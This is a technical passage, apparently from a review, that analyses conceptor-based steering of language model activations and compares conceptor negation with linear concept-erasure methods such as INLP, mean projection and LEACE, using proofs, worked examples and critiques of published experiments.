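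An operation that succeeds on one token can still make longer text incoherent. In a separate run, Razdan and Balamurugan applied the replacement rule with uncentred conceptors while the same models wrote whole answers in seven styles, such as optimistic or humorous. The average coherence score was 0 out of 100 for every style and every model, at both β = 1 and β = 2.

In 2025 Abreu, Postmus and colleagues moved on to affine conceptor maps. According to Razdan and Balamurugan, these maps include centring and amplify chosen directions.

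### One conceptor for both poles

Each conceptor in these word tasks described a single task. In May 2026, Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues instead fitted one conceptor to both poles of a concept. They studied sentiment, political leaning and depression, using 100 pairs of contrasting sentences for each. They analysed the geometry in two Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters, and a Qwen model with 3 billion. They generated text with only the Gemma models.

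A classifier scored the steered and unsteered answers to each prompt. The win ratio is the share of prompts for which the steered answer expressed the target more strongly. On the smaller Gemma model, the best conceptor settings reached win ratios of 0.70 to 0.82 in most layers, compared with 0.50 to 0.62 for two additive methods.

Those figures make the conceptor look better than it is, because Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues chose the best settings for each layer on only 50 prompts. They tried 63 combinations of aperture and strength for conceptors, but only four strengths for each additive method. If no setting had any effect and each won half the time by luck, the best of 63 independent settings would score about 0.67 on average, and the best of four about 0.57. Real settings resemble one another, so the search would have produced a smaller gap, and the search can't account for a ratio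 of 0.82.

They then tested on 500 new prompts.

| Model | Concept | Conceptor | Better additive method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | Sentiment | 0.68 | 0.56 |
| Gemma 2B | Political leaning | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| Gemma 2B | Depression | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Gemma 9B | Sentiment | 0.72 | 0.61 |
| Gemma 9B | Political leaning | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| Gemma 9B | Depression | 0.57 | 0.55 |

With 500 prompts, a win ratio has a standard error of about 0.02. The advantage is clear for sentiment and for political leaning in the larger model, and doubtful for the rest.

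The additive methods were also at a disadvantage by design. One adds the average activation of all 200 sentences, and the other adds the difference between that average and the average for random sentences. Neither vector points towards a pole, yet each prompt called for more of one pole, with half the prompts for each. The standard additive method instead adds the difference between the two poles' averages. For sentiment, this vector won on 64% of the positive prompts and 16% of the negative ones, and the reversed vector won on 21% and 72%. The conceptor won on 76% and 48%. Choosing the vector to match each prompt's pole would average 68%, compared with 62% for the conceptor, but it requires knowing the pole in advance. The conceptor's advantage is that it uses the same matrix for both poles.

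Fitting both poles together seemed essential in May, when the leading directions of either pole alone captured so little of the difference between them. In their November 2026 paper, Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues traced much of that gap to centring, the choice of which mean each fit subtracts. They measured how much of the contrast in an unseen group of reviews the 20 leading directions captured. For sentiment in the smaller Gemma model, when each fit subtracted its own mean, both poles together captured 76 percent and either alone captured about 50 percent. When all the fits subtracted the same mean, which lay between the poles, either pole alone captured 78 to 80 percent, slightly more than both together.

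### Fluency and strength

The main result of the May study is that conceptors broke the model's text in fewer settings than the two other methods did. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues call a setting degenerate if its answers are on average more than twice as long as the unsteered ones, which usually means that the model repeats itself until it runs out of space. By this measure, 58 percent of the settings were degenerate for the simpler additive method, 30 percent for the other, and 13 percent for conceptors.

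The 13 percent applies only to interpolation. With replacement, 38 percent of conceptor settings were degenerate, which is worse than the better additive method. But interpolation steered less well, with a median win ratio of 0.40 for sentiment and 0.38 for political leaning, compared with 0.52 and 0.50 for replacement. A typical interpolation setting thus kept the text intact but didn't move it in the intended direction. The percentages of degenerate settings also depend on which strengths the researchers searched, since including stronger additions would produce more failures.

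Steering can change text in unintended ways even when the text stays fluent. When asked what it loves most about its family, the unsteered model answered that it is a language model and has no family. With the sentiment conceptor, it wrote warmly about its supportive relatives and their annual camping trips. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues present this as successful steering. The answer does contain more sentiment, but it no longer describes the model correctly.

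In a multiple-choice test, a conceptor for political leaning, fitted equally to left-wing and right-wing sentences, raised the average probability of the left-wing option from 0.64 to 0.80. It evidently amplified a preference the model already had, much as replacement pushes each point in the toy layer outwards on its own side. After the instruction "You are a republican", the unsteered model chose the left-wing option 50 percent of the time and the right-wing one 44 percent. A conceptor raised these to 54 and 46 percent and eliminated the neutral answers.

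### What a conceptor keeps at aperture 10

The trace of a conceptor indicates how selective it is. The trace is the sum of all the factors and equals the quota times the number of dimensions. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues report the following traces, averaged over layers, at α = 10, the widest aperture in their steering experiments:

| Model | Sentiment | Political leaning | Depression |
|---|---|---|---|
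| Gemma 2B | 196.4 | 197.3 | 197.8 |
| Gemma 9B | 197.7 | 197.9 | 198.3 |
| Qwen 3B | 188.7 | 191.5 | 193.8 |

With 200 sentences, the conceptor's trace cannot exceed 200. In the smaller Gemma model, the sentiment conceptor keeps an average of 98 percent of each of the 200 directions that the sentences span. It completely removes the other 2,104 of the layer's 2,304 directions. At this aperture, the conceptor keeps half of a direction with a variance of only 0.01, and nearly every direction in the sentences has more variance than that. The conceptor is therefore almost a hard projection onto the span of the sentences.

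That span contains much more than sentiment. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues note in November that the group's sentence pairs include "I feel great today" and "I feel bad today". The activations for these sentences also reflect topic, grammar, the first person and accidental differences in wording. *A conceptor by any other name* makes the same point about a set of 275 vectors for personas, such as a pirate or an accountant. Most of the 274 directions that separate these vectors come from small, irrelevant variation, so the post calls intervening on all of them "a terrible idea".

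Negating a saturated conceptor has a correspondingly broad effect. In the smaller Gemma model at α = 10, NOT would remove about 98 percent of an average direction in the span. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues write that negating sentiment preserves at least 80 percent of the structure for political leaning, because the two concepts overlap so little. But that overlap is between the ten leading directions of each concept, while the negated conceptor covers all 200 directions, including those ten. Negation therefore removes at least as much of the political structure as they estimate, and probably much more.

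They also interpret the traces as a measure of complexity, because sentiment has the lowest trace and depression the highest in all three models. On Gemma, the traces differ by less than one and a half directions out of 200. A narrower aperture would give a better comparison, because the traces could differ more there.

Saturation also limits what we can learn about layers from the quota. Larger activations raise the quota at a fixed aperture, whether or not they carry more information about the concept. In their November paper, Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues compared the quota with how well classifiers could detect a concept at each layer, using five models and six datasets. The average correlation was 0.79, but it dropped to 0.22 once they controlled for layer depth and overall variance. Choosing the layer with the highest quota gave slightly worse classifiers than always choosing the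 middle layer.

### "Abortion but not LGBTQ rights"

The May study also tested AND-NOT on the smaller Gemma model, using two pairs of concepts. For each pair, Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues wrote 300 multiple-choice questions, such as what the federal government's top priority should be. Each question had four options in random order: one involving both concepts, two involving one concept each, and one neutral. The researchers measured the probabilities that the model assigned to the letters A, B, C and D, rather than having it write an answer.

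The political and sentiment conceptors overlap little, while those for abortion and LGBTQ rights overlap much more, at about 0.5. The table gives the average probability of an option without steering and with AND-NOT, which keeps the first concept named in each pair and suppresses the second.

| Pair | Option | Unsteered | AND-NOT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, not political | Sentiment only | 0.27 | 0.33 |
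| Sentiment, not political | Political only | 0.28 | about 0.28 |
| Sentiment, not political | Neutral | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| Abortion, not LGBTQ | Abortion only | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| Abortion, not LGBTQ | LGBTQ only | 0.31 | 0.22 |

In the second pair, AND-NOT made the wanted concept more likely and the unwanted one less likely. The model's final choices moved in the same direction, with "abortion only" rising from 19 to 30 percent of questions. NOT accounted for a small part of the gain, since the abortion conceptor alone raised the probability of "abortion only" to 0.25.

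In the first pair, by contrast, NOT accounts for most of the rise to 0.33, since the sentiment conceptor alone reached only 0.28. The extra probability came from the neutral option, while the political option, which NOT was supposed to suppress, hardly changed. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues likewise say that AND-NOT sharpened the model's preference without removing a large shared subspace.

These results come from each method's best configuration, apparently chosen using the same questions it was tested on, so they probably overstate what a new user would get. Still, a rise from 19 to 30 percent on 300 questions is too large to dismiss as luck.

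The fall from 0.31 to 0.22 is suppression, and the test could not have established removal. With four options, a model with no preference would score 0.25. A model that can still interpret the LGBTQ option but favors it slightly less than the others would score 0.22, and a model that can no longer interpret it might score the same. The fall also does not include the option that combines both concepts, which mentions LGBTQ rights too. Determining whether the model still has the information would require asking it about the topic directly or examining its activations.

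In the same tests, plain AND raised the probability of the "both" option from 0.26 to 0.32 for political leaning and sentiment, and from 0.29 to 0.34 for abortion and LGBTQ rights. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues conclude that AND needs concepts that overlap, partly because the model did not choose "both" any more often for political leaning and sentiment. The probabilities do not support this conclusion, since that pair has little overlap but gained slightly more. The outcome also depends on how the program handles zero eigenvalues in AND.

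In November, Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues were more cautious about the operations. They wrote that direct experiments are still needed to establish what Boolean combinations do to meaning.

### When a complement expands every direction

All these tests compare a steered model with an unsteered one or with another method. Razdan and Balamurugan asked which part of the intervention deserves the credit. They studied the centred form of NOT with a gain:

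x → m + β(I − C)(x − m)

Here C and m come from answers that show an unwanted trait, such as sycophancy. Both β and C determine whether the map shrinks whatever is typical of sycophantic answers, as the name "complement" suggests.

Take a deviation from m along a direction of variance λ. The negated conceptor multiplies it by 1/(1 + α²λ), and the gain then multiplies the result by β. The full gain is therefore

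β/(1 + α²λ)

This is below 1 only if α²λ is greater than β − 1. Razdan and Balamurugan used α = 0.05 and β = 2, the combination that Postmus and Abreu had found best for GPT-J, so a direction shrinks only if its variance exceeds 400. The 21 conceptors cover seven traits in each of three models, and their largest factor is 0.17, which corresponds to a variance of about 82. The complement, scaled by β, multiplies that direction by 2 × (1 − 0.17) = 1.66, so all 21 complements expand every direction by a factor between 1.66 and 2.

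For Llama, the factors are so small that the full gain never falls below 1.995. The map is then almost the same as one with no conceptor, x → m + 2(x − m), which doubles every activation's distance from the average sycophantic activation, m. This equals 2(x − m/2), so it subtracts half of m and doubles the result. Since the next layer rescales its input, the subtraction probably matters more than the doubling. The method would then mostly be steering by addition rather than filtering.

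We can't tell from expansion in the activations alone how the text changes. Moving away from the average sycophantic activation might well make answers less sycophantic, but the matrix may not contribute to that effect.

### Leaving out only the matrix

To measure the matrix's contribution, Razdan and Balamurugan compared the complement with a control map, x → m + β(x − m), that used the same average m, gain, layer, prompts and random seeds. The two maps differ by βC(x − m). On activations from questions not used for fitting, the typical size of this difference was between 0.09 and 7.8 percent of the distance the control moved an activation.

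They generated answers with both maps for four traits (sycophancy, hallucination, optimism and apathy) in the three models. Twenty questions with two samples each gave 40 pairs of answers for each of the twelve combinations of trait and model, or 480 pairs in total. Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored how strongly each answer showed the trait on a scale from 0 to 100.

Keeping the matrix changed the average score by between −4.75 and +5.25 points, depending on the trait and model. The 95 percent interval included zero in all twelve cases. Removing the matrix also had no clear effect on coherence, but 872 of the 960 answers received the top coherence score, so an improvement would have been hard to detect.

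Even so, 285 of the 480 pairs differed in wording. A language model picks each token partly at random, and a tiny change in the activations can change one token and therefore the rest of the answer. A random disturbance of the same size might have changed as many answers. The study did not test one, so the different wording is not evidence that the matrix removes anything in particular.

The intervals are too wide to show that the matrix has no effect. For sycophancy in the larger Qwen model, for example, the average change was −4.75 with an interval from −13 to +2, which is consistent with either a useful reduction or no reduction.

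The scoring adds further doubt. A second language model's scores for individual answers were close to Gemini's, with a rank correlation of 0.89, but the two sometimes differed on the matrix's effect. On five pairs of answers from the smallest Qwen model, the matrix raised the sycophancy score by 18 points under Gemini's scoring but lowered it by 10 under the second model's. No human raters checked either model's scores.

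### Larger apertures

The matrix has a larger effect at a wider aperture. Razdan and Balamurugan recomputed the maps for several apertures, keeping β at 2. The last column compares the matrix's effect on held-out activations with the movement under the matched control.

| Aperture α | Smallest full gain | Complements that shrink any direction | Size of the matrix's effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.66 | 0 of 21 | 0.09 to 7.8% |
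| 0.1 | 1.10 | 0 of 21 | 0.4 to 25% |
| 0.2 | 0.47 | 4 of 21 | 1.5 to 55% |
| 0.5 | 0.09 | 14 of 21 | 8 to 94% |
| 2 | 0.006 | 21 of 21 | 53 to 130% |

At α = 2, every complement shrinks at least one direction, though some only mildly. For humour in Llama, the smallest full gain is about 0.8. Every complement also doubles the directions in which the data don't vary. Each conceptor comes from 100 centred activations, which span at most 99 directions, so even the smallest model, with 1,536 dimensions, has at least 1,437 directions with a full gain of 2 at any aperture.

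Razdan and Balamurugan generated no text at these larger apertures. Their negative result covers one setting, four traits and models of at most 8 billion parameters, so a well-chosen aperture might still let the matrix suppress a trait. The best aperture may also differ between models, because at α = 0.05 the largest factor was 0.17 in one and 0.002 in another.

They also checked whether a newly trained classifier could still detect the trait after NOT, but this does not measure what the model writes.

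### Is it the matrix in the November results?

The strongest evidence that conceptors can steer longer text comes from the November study by Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues, which tested five models of 2 to 9 billion parameters on 596 inputs each. The inputs were reviews, political statements and sentences about depression or wellbeing, and the goal was to strengthen whatever each input expressed. A language model, GPT-6-Luna, compared each steered answer with the unsteered one without knowing which was which. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that the steered answer won. Ties count as failures, so a method with no effect would score well below 50.

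| Method | Wins |
|---|---|
| Full conceptor | 47.1 |
| Conceptor reduced to its leading direction | 50.1 |
| Adding the difference between the poles | 13.4 |
| Adding the average of both poles | 14.4 |
| Amplifying the line between the poles | 11.8 |
| Asking for stronger expression in the prompt | 74.4 |
| Showing eight examples in the prompt | 75.1 |

Both conceptor filters beat all three activation-based alternatives in every model and for every pole. The filters lost by a wide margin to a simple request in the prompt, except for wellbeing, where the request won 50 percent of comparisons and the conceptors won about 60 percent.

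The one-direction filter did slightly better than the full one. Researchers use a conceptor instead of a single vector because it keeps many directions, each to the right degree, but the additional directions didn't help in this test. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues suggest that reconstructing activations may require more directions than influencing behaviour does.

If the extra directions don't matter, why did the conceptor filters do so much better than amplifying a single line? One possible explanation lies in the average m. The filters used the centred form and mixed its output with the original activation:

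x → (1 − s)x + s(m + C(x − m))

This pulls the activation towards m in every direction that C removes, whereas the line amplifier does not change the activation in those directions. The researchers computed m from activations recorded while the model processed eight examples of the desired behaviour. Such examples work very well in the prompt, and pulling the activation towards m may partly recreate their effect. Adding the average of both poles had little effect, which counts somewhat against this explanation, but addition shifts an activation without reducing its differences from m.

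Setting C to zero in Razdan and Balamurugan's method and comparing the answers would settle the matter. With everything else unchanged, the rule becomes x → (1 − s)x + sm. None of the three alternatives in the November comparison makes this change.

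## Does NOT make a concept unreadable?

The steering experiments evaluated NOT by the text that a model wrote. Questions of fairness or privacy are usually about the activations themselves, such as whether anyone can still tell from a filtered activation that an answer was sycophantic or that a biography describes a woman. If a linear classifier could detect the concept before a soft NOT, another linear classifier can detect it afterwards. Concept erasure methods try to prevent this, and they start from a precise definition of erasure.

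### A definition of linear erasure

Each activation x has a label z, which is 1 if the concept is present and 0 if absent. A linear predictor computes a score w'x + b, and a loss function penalises scores that fit the label badly. The concept is linearly erased if, for every convex loss, no w and b give a lower average loss than the best constant score. Convex losses include squared error and the cross-entropy loss of logistic regression.

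Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, prove that this is equivalent to a condition that is much easier to check. Let μ₁ and μ₀ be the average activations with and without the concept, and let d = μ₁ − μ₀. The concept is linearly erased exactly when d = 0. For two classes, the proof is short:

- Suppose d = 0. For a convex loss, the average loss over a class is at least the loss at that class's average score (Jensen's inequality). Both classes have the same average score, so a predictor that always outputs this score does at least as well.
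- Suppose d is not 0, and let p be the share of activations with the concept. Start logistic regression at its best constant score, with w = 0. The gradient of the loss with respect to w is −p(1 − p)d, so moving w slightly along d lowers the loss.

The covariance between x and z is p(1 − p)d, so the concept is also linearly erased exactly when this covariance is zero.

A layer might have two features, length and tone. The length feature records how long a text is and has mean 0 and variance 9. The tone feature is 0.5 for polite texts and −0.5 for rude ones, and the two kinds are equally common. Length is unrelated to politeness, so the difference between the polite and rude means is d = (0, 1), and an eraser has to close this gap.

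The definition concerns losses, and a linear rule can still be more accurate than chance when the two classes have equal means. Suppose a feature is 0 for all rude texts, −1 for 90 percent of polite texts and 9 for the other 10 percent. Both means are 0, so logistic regression learns to predict the same probability for every text. Yet the rule "polite if below −0.5" classifies 95 percent of a balanced sample correctly. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about AUROC, a common measure of how well a score ranks positive cases above negative ones.

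### Repeated projection and its cost

The earliest widely used eraser of this kind is INLP, which did better than NOT on BERT's SEAT scores. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, define it in three steps:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the label, and scale its weight vector w₁ to length 1.
2. Replace every activation x with (I − w₁w₁')x, which deletes the direction the classifier used.
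3. Train a new classifier on the result, delete its direction w₂, and repeat until no classifier beats guessing the most common label.

The directions are at right angles to one another, so after n rounds the combined edit is the projection I − w₁w₁' − … − wₙwₙ'. On GloVe word vectors, a linear classifier separated male-biased from female-biased words with 100 percent accuracy before the edit and 49.3 percent after 35 rounds. A small nonlinear network still reached 85 percent, so the result applies only to linear classifiers. Newer methods, such as the one in *MANCE* (Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar, 2026), try to close this gap.

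INLP needs many rounds because the direction that best separates two classes is often not the direction in which their means differ. Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022), in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, therefore delete d itself, a method they call mean projection:

x → x − d(d'x)/(d'd)

Mean projection closes the gap between the means with a single projection. In tests on word vectors, this was enough to remove linearly readable gender, while INLP needed 10 to 15 projections. In conceptor terms, mean projection is a hard NOT of the line through d.

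### How LEACE works

LEACE (least-squares concept erasure), the method of Belrose and colleagues, also closes the gap in one step, but changes the activations as little as possible. Let m be the mean of all activations and Σ their centred covariance matrix. For a label with two values and an invertible Σ, the formula reduces to

x → x − d · d'Σ⁻¹(x − m)/(d'Σ⁻¹d)

The fraction is an estimate, based on all the features, of how far the activation lies towards the concept. LEACE multiplies d by this fraction and subtracts the result from the activation.

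The guarantee holds because the formula makes the two class means equal. Their difference was d, and the formula subtracts d · (d'Σ⁻¹d)/(d'Σ⁻¹d), which is also d.

The formula also follows from minimising the mean squared change needed to close the gap. Let the edit be x → x − K(x − m), with K unknown. Closing the gap requires Kd = d. The mean squared change is the trace of KΣK', which is the sum of k'Σk over the rows k' of K, so we can choose each row separately. Minimising k'Σk with k'd fixed makes every row a multiple of (Σ⁻¹d)', and the condition Kd = d then gives K = dd'Σ⁻¹/(d'Σ⁻¹d).

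The general formula also covers labels with more than two values:

x → x − W⁺PW(x − m)

Here W is the pseudoinverse of Σ^(1/2), and W⁺ is the pseudoinverse of W. Multiplying by W "whitens" the data, giving every direction in which they vary a variance of 1. P is the orthogonal projection onto the directions that covary with the label after whitening. LEACE whitens the activations, applies a hard NOT to those directions, and reverses the whitening. *MidSteer* (2026) proves that if the data are already centred and white, projecting out a concept vector is the same as LEACE.

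A small change to the example shows how much the choice of eraser can matter. Suppose polite texts are slightly longer, so the length feature is n + 0.5 for polite texts and n − 0.5 for rude ones, where n is random with variance 9. The tone feature is still ±0.5, and d is now (1, 1).

| Eraser | What it leaves | Mean squared change |
|---|---|---|
| INLP | (0, 0) | 9.5 |
| Mean projection | (n/2, −n/2) | 5 |
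| LEACE | (n, 0) | 0.5 |

INLP's first classifier uses only the tone feature, which separates the texts perfectly, so the first projection removes tone. Length alone still predicts politeness slightly better than chance (57 percent of the time if n, the variation in length unrelated to politeness, is Gaussian), so the next round removes length too and nothing remains. Mean projection keeps half of n's variance. LEACE subtracts the tone value from both features, which removes the length difference due to politeness and leaves n intact.

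Belrose and colleagues saw a similar contrast when they erased part-of-speech information, with 18 categories, from single layers of BERT. Twenty rounds of INLP deleted 360 dimensions, compared with 17 for LEACE, yet after INLP a classifier could still beat guessing the most common category. They also report that *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) showed in theory and in experiments that INLP needlessly damages useful information unrelated to the concept.

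They also applied LEACE to every layer of several language models, fitting the erasers one layer at a time because each edit changes the activations that later layers receive. With part-of-speech information erased, the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model needed 1.73 bits to encode each byte of text, up from 0.69. Deleting the same number of random directions left it at 0.69. A related eraser that ignores correlations between features raised it to 3.24, which would have made the model look much more dependent on parts of speech than it did with LEACE.

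### What linear erasure leaves within groups

A concept can be linearly erased from a whole dataset and still be readable within part of it. In a chest X-ray study by He and colleagues, the task is to diagnose pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, and the sensitive attribute is whether the patient has a chest tube. The two are strongly associated.

Suppose that an eraser equalises the average activations of patients with and without a tube inside each diagnosis group. Across all patients, the gap between those with and without a tube is then

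(π₁ − π₀) × (the gap between the two diagnosis groups)

where π₁ and π₀ are the shares of patients with a collapsed lung among those with and without a tube. These shares differ, so closing the overall gap as well would require closing the gap between the diagnoses, and the linear signal for the diagnosis would disappear. An eraser that works on the whole dataset must either destroy this signal or leave tube status readable within the diagnosis groups. In their experiments, LEACE made the diagnosis harder to predict, yet tube status remained detectable among patients with the same diagnosis.

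This may also explain a result of Belrose and colleagues on short biographies. After LEACE removed the linearly readable gender information from BERT's activations, the accuracy of a classifier that predicts a person's profession fell only from 79.3 to 77.3 percent. The typical difference between its hit rates for men and women in the same profession fell from 0.198 to 0.084, but rose again to 0.158 when they retrained the classifier on the erased activations. This difference compares men and women within a profession, and LEACE's guarantee does not cover such subgroups.

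### Why a soft NOT cannot erase a concept

A soft NOT cannot meet the definition even for the whole dataset. Let C be a conceptor computed at a finite aperture, so that each of its eigenvalues c is below 1. Write the filter as

x̃ = m + A(x − m), with A = β(I − C) and β > 0

This applies to the centred form, and to the uncentred form if m = 0. The eigenvalues of A are β(1 − c), which are all positive, so A is invertible.

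The filter A changes the gap between the class means from d to Ad. Since A is invertible, Ad is zero only if d was already zero. A soft NOT therefore can't make a linearly readable concept linearly unreadable.

Razdan and Balamurugan prove a stronger version by constructing the new readout. Suppose that w'x + b was a good score for the original activations. Choose v = A⁻¹w and use the score

v'x̃ + b + (w − v)'m

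Substituting the definition of x̃ gives v'm + w'(x − m) + b + w'm − v'm, which is w'x + b. The new predictor gives each filtered activation the same score that the old predictor gave the original activation, so its accuracy and loss are also the same.

Other conceptor operations do not avoid the problem. Applying the filter ten times multiplies the gap by A¹⁰, which is also invertible. Joining several soft conceptors with OR gives another soft conceptor with eigenvalues below 1, so its negation is also invertible. The general reason, which Ravfogel and colleagues mention in passing, is that a linear map that loses no dimensions has an inverse, so it cannot hide anything from all linear classifiers.

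The new readout may be harder to learn. A classifier needs a weight ten times larger to undo a factor of 0.1, and most training procedures penalise large weights. A strongly shrunken signal may effectively be lost if there are few examples, limited numerical precision or noise added after the filter. But this depends on the classifier and the data, so it doesn't guarantee that an untested classifier will fail to read the concept.

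### Variance is not association with a label

Apart from the problem of invertibility, a negated conceptor may also shrink the wrong features. In the earlier example of a layer where length is unrelated to politeness, the correlation matrix is R = diag(9, 0.25), and at α = 1 the conceptor is C = diag(0.9, 0.2). NOT therefore multiplies the length feature by 0.1 and the tone feature by 0.8.

| Filter | Standard deviation of length | Values of tone | Tone's share of the variance |
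|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | ±0.5 | 3% |
| NOT, α = 1 | 0.3 | ±0.4 | 64% |
| NOT, α = 10 | 0.003 | ±0.019 | 97% |
| LEACE | 3 | 0 | 0% |

After NOT, every label can still be read from the sign of the tone feature. The filter has removed most of the variation unrelated to politeness and made politeness the most prominent feature in the layer. LEACE instead removes tone and leaves length unchanged.

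NOT can leave a concept readable because a conceptor depends only on how much the activations vary in each direction, not on the labels. If the data is whitened, for example, every direction has variance 1, and the conceptor is the identity matrix multiplied by α²/(1 + α²). It therefore treats the direction that carries the label like all the others. LEACE can still find that direction because it also uses the covariance with the label.

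Fitting the conceptor only to polite texts does not fix this. Without centring, their tone value of 0.5 contributes 0.25 to R, so the filter is the same as before. With centring, their tone feature has no variance, so NOT leaves it at full strength while shrinking length to a tenth. The centred conceptors of Razdan and Balamurugan have this limitation, since they describe how the answers showing a trait differ from one another. The average difference between those answers and answers without the trait goes into the mean, which centring subtracts.

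### What the hard limit deletes

A hard NOT is not invertible, so the proof does not apply to it. If H is the projection onto some subspace, I − H deletes that subspace and changes the gap from d to (I − H)d. A hard NOT therefore erases a concept exactly when d lies in that subspace.

At an infinite aperture, NOT deletes everything that the conceptor's data span, which in the example is both features. A reservoir's states usually span the whole space (*Controlling Recurrent Neural Networks by Diagonal Conceptors*, 2021), so NOT at this aperture would erase everything in the reservoir, including the unwanted pattern.

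In a language model, the activations from a few hundred sentences span only part of the layer's space. If the conceptor is uncentred and computed from both polite and rude sentences, the hard NOT maps all of those activations to the zero vector. This meets the definition on that data, but it also erases the sentences' topic, grammar and everything else recorded in the layer.

A hard NOT of polite texts alone may fail to remove tone at all. Suppose each text has two features, length and tone, and tone is 0 in polite texts and 1 in rude ones. The polite texts vary only in length, so the hard NOT deletes length and keeps tone. All polite texts become (0, 0) and all rude ones (0, 1), which makes them easier to tell apart than before.

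Rounding a conceptor's factors to 0 or 1 also makes it hard. Jaeger did this for incremental storage. In the table's example at α = 1, the factors 0.9 and 0.2 become 1 and 0, so the rounded NOT deletes the length feature and leaves tone unchanged.

Keeping only the leading directions has a similar weakness. Based on the capture figures for sentiment in the May study by Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues, deleting the ten leading directions of one pole would leave about 95 percent of the gap's length, and deleting the ten leading directions of both poles together could leave up to 22 percent.

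### Testing NOT with fresh probes

Razdan and Balamurugan compared NOT with the two erasers on real activations from their three models and seven traits. For each model and trait, they had 200 activations, half from answers generated under an instruction to show the trait and half under the opposite instruction. They used 120 to fit the filter or eraser, 40 to train a fresh probe on the edited activations, and the remaining 40 to test the probe. They rotated these roles five times, and no question appeared in more than one of the three parts.

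The probe was a logistic regression with a penalty on large weights. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on the two classes, so chance is 0.5. The table also gives the mean squared change as a percentage of the activations' total variance.

| Edit | Balanced accuracy | AUROC | Size of edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.893 | 0.928 | 0% |
| NOT, α = 0.05 | 0.893 | 0.928 | 0.09% |
| LEACE, 1 direction | 0.663 | 0.730 | 7.9% |
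| Random projection, 1 direction | 0.893 | 0.927 | 2.1% |
| INLP, 1 direction | 0.829 | 0.895 | 7.9% |
| INLP, 20 directions | 0.669 | 0.752 | 55% |
| Random projection, 20 directions | 0.891 | 0.927 | 44% |

NOT made no difference to the probe. LEACE lowered the probe's accuracy by 0.23 more than deleting a random direction did, with a 95 percent interval from 0.21 to 0.25. INLP needed 20 directions and an edit seven times as large to lower accuracy by about the same amount.

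The random projections show that the size of an edit matters much less than its direction. Deleting 20 random directions removed 44 percent of the variance and hardly affected the probe's accuracy, whereas LEACE removed 8 percent and brought accuracy much closer to chance. The methods ranked in the same order when Razdan and Balamurugan tested on instructions they had not used for fitting.

This is weak evidence about NOT in general, because the filter at α = 0.05 was so mild that almost any probe would have performed the same. The whole edit was nearly ninety times smaller than LEACE's. The invertibility proof is a better reason to expect information to survive at wider apertures, but it doesn't show how well a probe trained on 40 examples would do there. Accuracy could fall if NOT shrinks the informative directions most, or rise if NOT suppresses irrelevant variation that would interfere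 with the probe, as it does in the length and tone example.

LEACE did not reach 0.5 either. He and colleagues stress that its guarantee holds for the data used to fit the eraser, but not automatically for new data. The estimates of d and Σ came from only 120 activations with at least 1,536 dimensions, so the estimated gap differs somewhat from the true one, and a new probe can use the difference that remains. Testing LEACE on its fitting data gives a perfect result by construction, so only tests on held-out activations are informative.

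### Fitting a conceptor to a contrast

A conceptor could do better if its data isolated the concept. One way is to pair texts that differ only in politeness and compute the conceptor from the differences between their activations. In the example, each polite text has a rude partner of the same length, so every difference is (0, 1), and R is diag(0, 1). At α = 1, NOT keeps all of the length feature and half of the tone feature. At α = 10, it still keeps all of the length feature but only 1 percent of the tone feature. In the hard limit, it deletes only the tone feature, as LEACE does.

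Centring the differences would make this method fail, because it subtracts their mean, d, which is what the filter should find. In the example, every centred difference is zero, so NOT does nothing.

Real pairs also differ in ways unrelated to the concept. Razdan and Balamurugan computed conceptors from the paired differences for all 21 combinations of model and trait. In every case, these conceptors were spread over more directions than those fitted only to answers with the trait. They analysed only the geometry and did not use these conceptors to edit a model. A hard NOT of the full span of 100 uncentred differences would meet the definition on that data, because the span contains their average, d. But it could delete up to 100 directions, whereas LEACE deletes one.

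The narrowest contrast uses only the vector d. A conceptor fitted to d has one nonzero eigenvalue, and NOT multiplies the gap by 1/(1 + α²‖d‖²). In the hard limit, this becomes mean projection. The method then uses labels and deletes a direction completely, so little distinguishes it from an ordinary projection.

It still would not match LEACE in general. A conceptor and its negation are both symmetric matrices, but LEACE's matrix is symmetric only if d is an eigenvector of Σ, which means that the concept's direction is uncorrelated with all directions at right angles to it. This condition fails in the example where polite texts are longer, and there mean projection made an edit ten times larger than LEACE's.

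### When shrinking is enough

This is not a drawback of NOT if the goal is something other than erasure. Often the goal is to stop an irrelevant feature from dominating a comparison, as word frequency does in word vectors. Two equally polite texts with activations (3, 0.5) and (−3, 0.5) have a cosine similarity of −0.95 because they differ in length. After NOT at α = 1, the activations become (0.3, 0.4) and (−0.3, 0.4), and the similarity rises to 0.28. Tone now affects the comparison, and some information about length remains. Deleting length altogether would make the two activations identical.

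Yifei and colleagues similarly argue that soft debiasing can reduce bias while preserving more of a word's meaning than a hard projection does. This is plausible when the unwanted component is spread over many directions that also carry meaning, and when whatever reads the vectors will not adapt to the filter. A fixed similarity measure will not adapt, and neither will the later layers of a language model that nobody retrains, although a filter may disturb those layers in other ways.

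Better similarity scores are not evidence that a filter removed a particular concept. Haghighatkhah and colleagues found that INLP raised the SimLex correlation to 0.489, compared with 0.373 for mean projection, and brought two of three WEAT bias scores closer to zero. They got the same improvements by adding random projections after mean projection, though random directions aren't specific to gender. Negating a conceptor of gendered words also improves similarity scores, but attributing those gains to the removal of gender requires a comparable control.

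Invertibility can be useful when a filter turns out to damage something important. Multiplying the filtered activations by (I − C)⁻¹ recovers the originals, up to rounding error. LEACE and hard projections are not invertible, so the original activations can be restored only if someone saved them.

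## What changes when the network encodes a pattern nonlinearly?

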